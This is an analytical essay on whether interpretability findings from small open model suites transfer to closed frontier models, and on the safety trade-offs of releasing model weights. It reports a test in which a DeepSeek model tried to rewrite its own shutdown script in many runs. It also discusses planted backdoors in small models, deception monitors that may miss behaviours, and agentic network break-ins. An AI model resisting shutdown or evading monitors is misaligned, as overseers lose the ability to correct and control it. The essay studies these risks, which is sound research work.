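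Distillation needs a separate control, in which researchers train two models of the same size on the same text, one from scratch and one to imitate a larger teacher model. For the existing Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, developers could easily state whether each size had a teacher, how many tokens it was trained on, and which post-training steps it went through. Researchers could then measure trends only across sizes trained the same way, though in some families that might leave only two sizes.

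## Whether findings carry over to closed frontier models

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they infer most of what they believe about these models' internals from other models. This inference is safer for general findings than for specific ones. If head 7 of layer 10 copies names in an open model, a closed model is more likely to have a name-copying head somewhere than to have one in the same position.

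### Kinds of transfer

A method transfers if it gives useful results on the new model. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model, and a year later the company applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet. The technique could work on both models even if their features differed. A qualitative mechanism transfers if the new model solves a task by the same steps, even with different components. A numerical trend transfers if a formula fitted to small models gives the right value for a large one. A location transfers if the component that does a job is in the same place in both models.

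Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* divides claims about mechanisms more finely, using five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond.

| Axis | Two models match if |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job in both |
| Developmental | The component forms at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
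| Relational | It works with the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activity |

Trott considers a functional match the only one strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but matches on other axes add confidence. Induction heads match well across models on the first four axes. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and always depend on a head that tracks the previous token.

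Trott tested timing and position on those previous-token heads, using nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models. A head's score was the average share of attention it directed from each token to the one before it, measured on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. Timing was very regular, with strong previous-token attention appearing around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

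The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In the 14M model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was little pattern beyond a weak tendency for them to form in the middle layers.

These were close to the easiest conditions for agreement, with a simple mechanism, one basic design and the same training text. The agreement on timing is therefore weak evidence about Claude. The disagreement on position is more informative. If a new seed can move a head to another layer, a head's position in Pythia is no guide to its position in a closed model. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions.

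### The argument from convergence

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, make the most explicit case for transfer, in support of a proposal that developers publish small relatives of their large models. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. As models grow, their internal representations become more alike.
2. Abilities and other properties change smoothly with size.
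3. An intervention that works in a small model will therefore also work in a much larger one, once someone has translated it.

They expect an intervention found in a 1B model to keep steering the same concepts in a model of 70B or even 700B parameters.

The first step rests on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks of different sizes and designs converge on a shared representation because they learn from the same regularities in the world. Consistent with this hypothesis, Trott found that when two models of different sizes were compared, their previous-token heads followed more similar courses through training if both models were larger. However, the largest models compared had only 410 million parameters.

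A measurement on open models suggests that convergence is far from complete, at least at the sizes that individuals can study. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, followed up an Anthropic finding about one closed model family, whose middle layers contain directions that causally steer the output. For each of 4,096 common tokens, the method finds the direction in a layer's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token. A table K then records how strongly each pair of directions points the same way. Rotating all the directions together leaves the table unchanged, so it allows a comparison between models with different internal coordinates:

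CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

The score is 1 if the two geometries are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Two separate measurements of the same model scored about 0.997. Two different models, compared at the same relative depth, scored between 0.5 and 0.7. They share a good deal of structure, but a direction found in one model will probably transfer imperfectly to the other.

Some broad features did carry over. In all six models tested for this, the share of a small change's effect that reached the next token dropped sharply 60–70% of the way through the layers. The numbers need confirmation because Elie is not a specialist in the subject and had an AI model run the experiments almost autonomously and write the article.

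Even if two models' representations converged perfectly, the models could still compute with them differently. For example, they could represent cities and countries with the same geometry but use different circuits to recall which country a city is in. A steering vector (a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour) relies mainly on the geometry, but a claim about a circuit carries over only if the computation matches as well.

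### Superposition and single neurons

Upadhyay and colleagues also appeal to superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. They argue that larger networks gradually give each concept its own direction, while the directions stay the same across sizes. As evidence, they say Bricken and colleagues recovered thousands of shared features in models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters. But Bricken and colleagues studied a small one-layer model, so their work isn't evidence that features match across those sizes.

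In October 2026, Cammarata, of Goodfire, disputed superposition itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it and that most neurons are understandable one at a time. Cammarata examined neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activations separately because a neuron can do one thing when positive and another when negative. Roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger open models such as Kimi K3, but says the audits are preliminary and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

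Work on earlier models had suggested nearly the opposite. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. Tools have improved along with models, so the models may not explain the whole change. The early results led much of the field to work with sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. If Cammarata is right, that choice rested partly on a finding that did not carry over.

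Cammarata also trained an improved version of an old image classifier, InceptionV1, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons were broadly understandable at every size, but they were less specific in small versions, where one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models change with size in the same way, a direction for "deception" in a small model could correspond to many more specific directions in a large one. A monitor built on the small model might then catch common forms of deception but miss forms that only the large model distinguishes.

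The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many alternative groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could also distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

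inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether this sparsity holds elsewhere. The study covered 23 open models from 270M to 35B parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose. The last column below converts each rise into growth per tenfold increase in parameters, assuming a steady rate.

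| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

The trend runs in the same direction in every family, but its size varies. For a model 100 times larger than those tested, the Gemma rate implies about 20 times as many neurons per token and the Granite rate about three times as many. The Granite rate is the least certain because it comes from only a fourfold range of model sizes. At either rate, a complete account of one prediction by a frontier model could be too long for anyone to read, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

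The sparsity figure for Qwen3.6 also depends on which experts researchers count. Goodfire left out one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. Results may therefore not carry over between these models and dense suites such as Pythia.

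The related findings that Anthropic published in November are not necessarily evidence about Claude. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their opening example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where a neuron in the later layers promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

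Their claim is also narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested safety uses in open-weight models. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

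The published evidence on neurons therefore comes mainly from open models, even when a frontier developer's researchers produced it. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to transfer, but notes that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether they work on the laboratories' private designs. The writer also asks for tests on unusual text, including jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Those tests matter for safety because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may fail on the inputs an attacker would create.

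### From smooth trends to working interventions

The second step in Upadhyay and colleagues' argument is that properties change smoothly with size. This is true of loss but disputed for many abilities. It also supports their conclusion less than they suppose, because a smooth loss curve doesn't imply that a particular internal mechanism changes smoothly, or at all. Within Pythia, attention heads gained and lost roles while performance on the task held steady. Where researchers have fitted trends to internal measurements, as with evaluation awareness, the trend in one model family has often not appeared in another.

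For the third step, they cite two sets of experiments with steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a 0.5B Qwen model, so that a trigger phrase set off unwanted behaviour, and found a vector that suppressed it. They then trained a small network to translate activity between models and used it to transfer the vector to a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the rate with vectors made for those models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, transferred vectors usually performed within 5–10% of vectors made for the target model.

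Lee and colleagues (2025) used a linear formula, fitted to only 100,000 random tokens, to move seven steering directions from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models into the 8B model. The directions worked about as well there as ones found in the 8B model itself. They also found that the geometry of token embeddings is nearly the same from 1B to 70B. The two projects each used less than $80 of computing time, so other groups could easily repeat them.

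These results are encouraging for small jumps in size, but no vector was transferred into a model above 8B. The 70B figure covers only the embeddings, the layer where models are most expected to be similar. The Llama models may also be unusually easy cases, because Meta distilled the small ones. That strengthens the case for analog models, which developers would distil on purpose, but weakens the case for transferring a vector from Pythia to an unrelated closed model. Szablewski and colleagues also found that distillation can hide a model's quirks from interpretability tools.

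Translating a direction from one model to another also requires access to the internals of both. An outsider who finds a useful direction in an open model can give it to the closed model's developer, but can't fit the translation or check the result.

Upadhyay and colleagues report that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from a small GPT-2 model, recovered more than 90% of its normal performance. Burns and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment at OpenAI, described the result more modestly, as close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn from a weak model's answers, but it doesn't show that the two work alike internally. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that research on transfer is at an early stage and that behaviours unique to frontier models may have no counterpart in small ones.

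### Replications on larger and newer models

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tested this more directly by applying circuit analysis to Chinchilla, the company's closed 70B model. They studied how the model produces the letter that matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question after it has identified that answer. Standard methods, including activation patching, worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that produced the answer.

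The explanation was less successful than the methods. Some heads seemed to track an answer's place in the list, such as "the second item". This described the heads fairly well when the options were labelled A to D, but accounted for only part of what they did when the labels were random letters. Testing only ordinary questions would have missed this gap. The researchers had full access to a large closed model, which is rare, and outsiders still can't repeat the study.

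*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* shows that an explanation found in one model can hold in a second but weaken in a third. The prompts have this form: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. The original study by Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 6.9B, which is more than 50 times as large.

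Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, who ran the replication, first had to fix the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model could recall, but GPT-2 small ranked the correct answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. With better-filtered prompts, the main results held in both models, but the claim that factual information is concentrated at the subject of the sentence did not hold in Pythia.

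The division of labour between heads was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly favoured the copied answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. The models also differ in design and training data, and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Pythia. Even if a researcher had found the same pattern in all eight sizes of Pythia, they could still have been wrong to expect it in Llama.

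The result also depended on the prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the models favoured the copied answer much less. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers. Adjusting the heads that Ortu and colleagues had identified did little for subjects that were rare in the data. Dotsinski and colleagues would have found this problem even without testing another model. It is therefore worth checking whether a mechanism holds for other prompts in the same model before looking for it in a frontier model.

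### The gap in compute

The studies with the best controls also use the smallest models. We can compare these models with the frontier by training compute, which is roughly six operations per parameter for every training token (C = 6ND). Pythia 12B, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 2.2 × 10²² operations to train.

Developers usually keep such numbers secret for frontier models, but Anthropic disclosed an upper limit in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The table uses the rule above to compare that limit with several models.

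| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | How many times more 10²⁶ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the repeated Pythia runs | 410M | 300 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 136,000 |
| Pythia 12B | 12B | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 4,600 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.7B | 5.3 trillion | 8.6 × 10²² | 1,200 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 170 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32B | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 91 |

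Olmicro's largest model has less than a quarter of Pythia 12B's parameters, but Ai2 trained it on so much more text that it used nearly four times the compute. This puts it closer to the frontier than its size suggests. The best public evidence on how much results vary by chance comes from the models in the first row, which used less than 1/100,000 of the compute at the limit.

The last column gives the largest possible gap for most Claude models, not an estimate for any particular one. Anthropic says many used considerably less compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have used about 1,400 times as much as Pythia 12B. However, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

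Raw compute also understates the gap, because newer training recipes get more out of each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Pythia's training text dates from 2020, so it predates much of this improvement. If a modern recipe were ten times as efficient as Pythia's, the 4,600-fold gap in raw compute would effectively be 46,000-fold. The true multiplier is uncertain, because the experiments used very small models and easy tests, and the study could not include frontier developers' private improvements.

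Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The difference in scale between open suites and Claude is therefore smaller than many had assumed, but more of the remaining difference lies in methods that people who study open suites cannot see.

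### Differences that compute does not capture

A suite of base models corresponds at most to the first stage of a frontier model's training. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Reinforcement learning has become more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning.

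Studies of base models are still relevant to closed frontier models if later training mostly reuses mechanisms built in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap found evidence of this in open-weight models with planted behaviours, where fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had. But fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour is a much lighter intervention than the reinforcement learning used to train frontier models, and that reinforcement learning could build mechanisms that no base model has. OLMo 3's checkpoints let researchers look for such mechanisms on a smaller scale.

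Frontier models also use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described the institute's tests on a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Researchers can use a small model to study how one token influences the next few, but if a base model can't attempt the task, they can't use it to study how an agent keeps to a plan, notices that an attack has failed and tries another route.

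### How far open models trail closed ones

Some of these missing behaviours exist in the best open-weight models, which are much closer to the frontier than any suite. In July 2026, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

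These estimates cover one area, and the gap in performance can change even if the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its base models on a held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model six months behind would have trailed by 0.011 at the old rate, but would trail by 0.078 at the new one. AISI also made its estimate before it tested the GPT-6 models, so the open models of July may now be further behind than it estimated.

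Fully open suites trail by more, partly by choice. Non-profit groups built Pythia and Olmicro on much smaller budgets than the companies behind the leading open-weight models have, and they split those budgets among several model sizes. They also kept the models small so that universities could afford to retrain them. They could use only text they could publish, and they chose a uniform recipe over the best settings for each size. A suite also does not change after release. Researchers still use Pythia more than three years later because its checkpoints are well documented and they can compare new results with old ones, but Pythia has fallen further behind the frontier each year.

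Researchers are therefore better off using a suite to find out why a mechanism forms, and a large open-weight model to check whether it still exists after modern training, before a developer looks for it in a closed model. Finding it in the open-weight model would be fairly good evidence that the closed model has it too, though private training methods could still make the closed model different.

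### Which findings transfer best

The ranking below is a judgement about closed frontier models, which outsiders can rarely test directly. It assumes the original result was sound and held across a reasonable range of prompts.

| What someone hopes will carry over | How well it is likely to transfer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A research method | Well, at rising cost | Patching worked on Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet |
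| A simple mechanism that helps with predicting text | Fairly well | Induction heads appear in models of many sizes and designs |
| The order in which abilities develop | Fairly well in pretraining, unknown afterwards | Several families agree, but all are small |
| A steering direction | Well between related models up to 8B, uncertain beyond | Transferred vectors nearly matched native ones |
| The division of labour within a circuit | Unreliably | Specialised heads in Pythia 6.9B, much less so in Llama 3.1 8B |
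| The direction of a trend with size | Moderately | Four families need a smaller share of their neurons as they grow |
| The exact rate of a trend | Poorly | The same four families differ widely in rate |
| The position of one component | Hardly at all | A new seed can move a head to another layer |

The findings in the upper rows are more likely to carry over because the methods make few assumptions about what a model contains, and a mechanism such as induction is useful to almost any system that predicts text, so training tends to produce it repeatedly. The layer in which a particular head appears may not carry over, since nothing in training rewards a model for putting it there. It is harder to predict whether findings about deception, refusal or awareness of being tested will carry over, because they depend on post-training, which differs between companies. For these, an open model can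 show that something is possible and provide a way to look for it, but only a test on the closed model can show whether it is there.

Negative results deserve the least trust. If researchers search every model in a suite for signs of scheming and find none, the models may be too weak to scheme, so the result gives almost no reassurance about a model trained with thousands of times more compute. A positive result at least gives a developer something specific to test for.

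## What the scientific value implies for decisions to release models

The best scientific evidence for open suites comes from small base models, while most public debate about release concerns capable assistants. The argument that connects the two has three premises:

- Suites give outsiders safety knowledge that they cannot get in other ways.
- Much of that knowledge comes from control and documentation, not from high capability.
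- The risk of misuse rises with capability.

If these claims are true, small documented suites are easy to justify, because they offer much of the scientific benefit at little risk. The same reasoning doesn't settle whether a developer should release frontier weights. A frontier model released without its training history lacks the control and documentation that these suites provide, and it carries far more risk.

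### Knowledge that outsiders cannot get in other ways

This premise holds for a limited amount of research. Without the public checkpoints and data, outsiders could not have tracked how circuits developed during Pythia's training or tested forecasts of what its largest model would memorise. But most research on model internals needs only final weights, and companies discovered induction heads and scaling laws using private models.

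A new suite is also worth less if researchers can already answer the same questions with an older one. Pythia will remain available whatever Ai2 does, so the value of releasing Olmicro depends on what it adds, such as abilities that Pythia's models never acquired and several stages of base training. Another suite with the same sizes and stages as Olmicro would add much less, unless it varied something new, such as the seed or the training text.

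### Behaviours that only capable models show

Some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most do not occur in small base models. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A 2.7B base model can't attempt such a task, so better documentation of Olmicro would not help anyone study this behaviour. For this research, a model like DeepSeek's is valuable because it is more capable and researchers can run it without the filters that hide much of the behaviour.

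This is a good reason to want some capable open-weight models, but several already exist, and a researcher who studies resistance to shutdown can download one today. Another release helps only if researchers can learn something from it that they can't learn from the existing models. Because open models trail closed ones by months, outsiders can expect to study many of today's frontier behaviours fairly soon without any change in policy. The delay still matters because a closed model may have millions of users before anyone outside the company can examine a similar one.

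A capable model's weights also don't show where a behaviour came from. Concordia AI could show that the model tampered with its shutdown script, but could not tell from the weights whether this came from stories about AI in the pretraining text or from rewards for finishing tasks. A smaller model with a full training record may be more useful for finding the cause. Tice and colleagues found that text about AI had large effects in 6.9B models, which are far from the frontier. The premise about control and documentation is therefore sound for research into the causes of dangerous behaviour, but weak for research into whether such behaviour exists at all.

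### How closely risk follows capability

The general link between capability and misuse is hard to dispute. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model independently found thousands of new security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers, and wrote code that could exploit them. No model in an open suite can do anything comparable.

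There are exceptions, though. Even modest image generators can make fake sexual images of real people. General ability can also be a poor guide to risk, because a model that trails the frontier on average may lead it in one dangerous subject. DeepSeek holds that risk depends on a model's tendencies, resources and surroundings as well as its abilities, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026). For example, a model that can deceive people poses a different risk if it is also inclined to do so.

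Pythia and Olmicro still do not appear dangerous, because small general text models are weak at nearly everything. But small size alone does not show that a suite is safe to release. A suite of small models trained on virus genomes, for example, would need its own assessment.

Mistakes in releasing a model are more serious when its weights are open, because users can remove its safeguards and filters that run on the developer's servers don't come with the download. Developers therefore need to judge a model by what it can do without these protections. Filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is harder to undo, but their models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

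Release is also irreversible. As Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, puts it, there is no "kill switch", because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A developer that waits can still release later, so waiting preserves a choice. Suppose the developer can publish now or spend T months on tests first. Waiting is worthwhile if

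p × H > b × T

where p is the chance that the tests reveal a reason to withhold the weights, H is the harm that withholding them would prevent, and b is the research value lost in each month of delay. With invented numbers, if a month's delay costs 1 unit and three months of tests have a 2% chance of finding a serious problem, waiting pays when the harm exceeds 3/0.02 = 150 units. For a small suite, H is probably so low that a long delay only wastes researchers' time. For a near-frontier model, estimates of H could differ by orders of magnitude, so the formula can't settle the decision, though it does explain why a short round of testing is usually worth its cost.

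H can also change after release. Users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, which would make the model more dangerous than it appeared in testing. Improved defences would make it less dangerous, which is why Thinking Machines Lab expects some models it holds back today to become safer to release. A developer that hosts its model can respond to either change.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders benefit too, since they can run a capable model on their own systems, search their software for flaws and build new safety tools. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers probably depends on the threat. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that defending against a new pathogen takes years even in the best case. Thinking Machines Lab calls the net effect on security uncertain, and the evidence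 doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

### Open recipes and faster AI development

Another objection to release, which applies even to models that nobody could misuse, is that the documentation that makes a suite useful to science also helps other developers train better models. Patel and Han found that better data had improved training efficiency more than better model designs had, so a published dataset may help a competitor more than published weights would. Some suites are meant to help developers in this way. Magnusson and colleagues, for example, built theirs so that developers could use small experiments to choose better training data.

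Lambert, an advocate of openness, credits it with much of the progress in AI and gives long-term innovation, along with safety, as a reason to build open models. For anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, this contribution to progress is a drawback.

Releasing suites like Pythia and Olmicro probably does little to speed up frontier development. The leading companies have private recipes that are probably better than anything in a public suite, so they have less to learn from one. Groups further behind can learn more, which may strengthen competition but does not directly move the frontier. Publishing a new method that frontier developers don't yet have is a greater concern, but a safety suite does not need one. A suite with a slightly dated recipe is still good for most experiments on how circuits form or what a model memorises. It would be less useful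 for learning about current models, so developers of suites have to weigh that usefulness against the risk of speeding up the field. No study has measured how much open recipes have done so.

### Marginal risk in two cases

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. It objects to studies that showed a model giving harmful information without checking whether a web search would have given the same. The table applies the framework to a 2.7B suite like Olmicro and to a hypothetical open-weight model close to the frontier.

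| Step | 2.7B suite with data and checkpoints | Near-frontier open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Spam, or repetition of personal details from the training text | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Estimate the risk without the release | Stronger models are already free to download | Weaker open models exist, and closed ones have safeguards |
| Consider existing defences | Spam filters, removal of personal data | Software patches, monitoring of hosted models, controls on materials |
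| Look for evidence of added risk | Little to expect, and cheap to check | Needs expert tests without safeguards and after further training |
| Judge how easily society can defend itself | Existing defences should be enough | Quickly for some software flaws, slowly for pathogens |
| State the uncertainty | Low | High, because users may find abilities that testers missed |

The suite's checkpoints do not much change the assessment of whether to release it, because earlier versions of a small base model are mostly weaker than the final one and none has safeguards that could be removed. The training data can pose a separate privacy problem, but the models add little to it, because someone who wants personal details from a public dataset can search the text directly.

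The comparison also suggests that suites could safely include much larger models. OLMo 3 32B, which is fully open, is much less capable than the strongest open-weight models. As long as more capable models are free to download, a documented suite of 32B or even 70B models would add little risk of misuse while letting researchers study abilities that Olmicro lacks. The main limit on such suites appears to be cost.

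Whether to release a near-frontier model depends on facts that only testing can supply. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab ran internal tests for dangerous knowledge, broad misuse and harmful content in 17 languages, as well as a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. Four outside organisations also tested the models: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for risks to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

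The company rightly treats that finding as necessary but not sufficient. A model with no new dangerous abilities can still make existing ones easier to use, so the company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would do this.

A more general weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves. If each new open model were 5% more dangerous than the strongest before it, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the danger would have grown by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). One careless release would also make it easier for everyone else to justify a similar model. A documented suite whose models are all weaker than the strongest open model avoids this problem because it doesn't raise the baseline. Models that do raise it have to be judged against a fixed limit on acceptable harm as well as against existing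 models.

### What developers and commentators propose

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases most of its models as open weights, combines both kinds of test in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. It now rates each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three tiers.

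| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

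DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, and approval to host a model doesn't count as approval to release its weights. Both rules follow from what users can do with downloaded weights. A suite like Olmicro would be rated L1 in all four areas. Because the tiers are relative, a model rated L3 today would probably drop to L1 once others overtake it. The policy may therefore delay the release of strong models more often than it prevents their release.

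Much depends on the company's own judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts attend only when the company invites them. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing the full safety analysis of the strongest models. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

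Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, prefers mandatory tests. In a post on 27 July 2026, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants governments to require that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from universities. Under such a rule, Pythia and Olmicro would need no tests, but any near-frontier model would have to pass them.

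Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Whether the rules would have that effect depends on where the threshold lies and who runs the tests. Exempting academic models would protect research suites but not a start-up whose model is just above the threshold.

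The law firm Mishcon de Reya has a different criticism of Anthropic's argument about China. It accepts that keeping strong AI from the wrong governments may be good US policy, but says this is not a safety argument. Amodei himself separates the two concerns to some extent, saying that his main fear, an authoritarian state with the most powerful models, has nothing to do with whether anyone publishes the models' weights.

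Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which developers anywhere can study, modify and improve. The comparison fits a documented suite better than it fits weights alone. A programmer can read source code to learn why a program behaves as it does, but can learn very little from reading billions of weights. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and the code that processed it, which most open-weight developers keep private.

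Lambert makes that distinction and reserves "open source" for releases with data and code. He considers openness a foundation of education and scientific progress, and worries that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem because its leading companies are so closed. He also lists other reasons people give for open models, including profit, personal freedom and the fear that a few organisations will control the technology. These reasons are worth keeping separate, because a small suite serves science well but does almost nothing to spread power. A company or government with only Olmicro can't compete with one that has a frontier model. Someone whose main concern is concentrated power has a reason to want capable weights released, but must weigh it against the risk of misuse, and Pythia's scientific value doesn't help with that decision.

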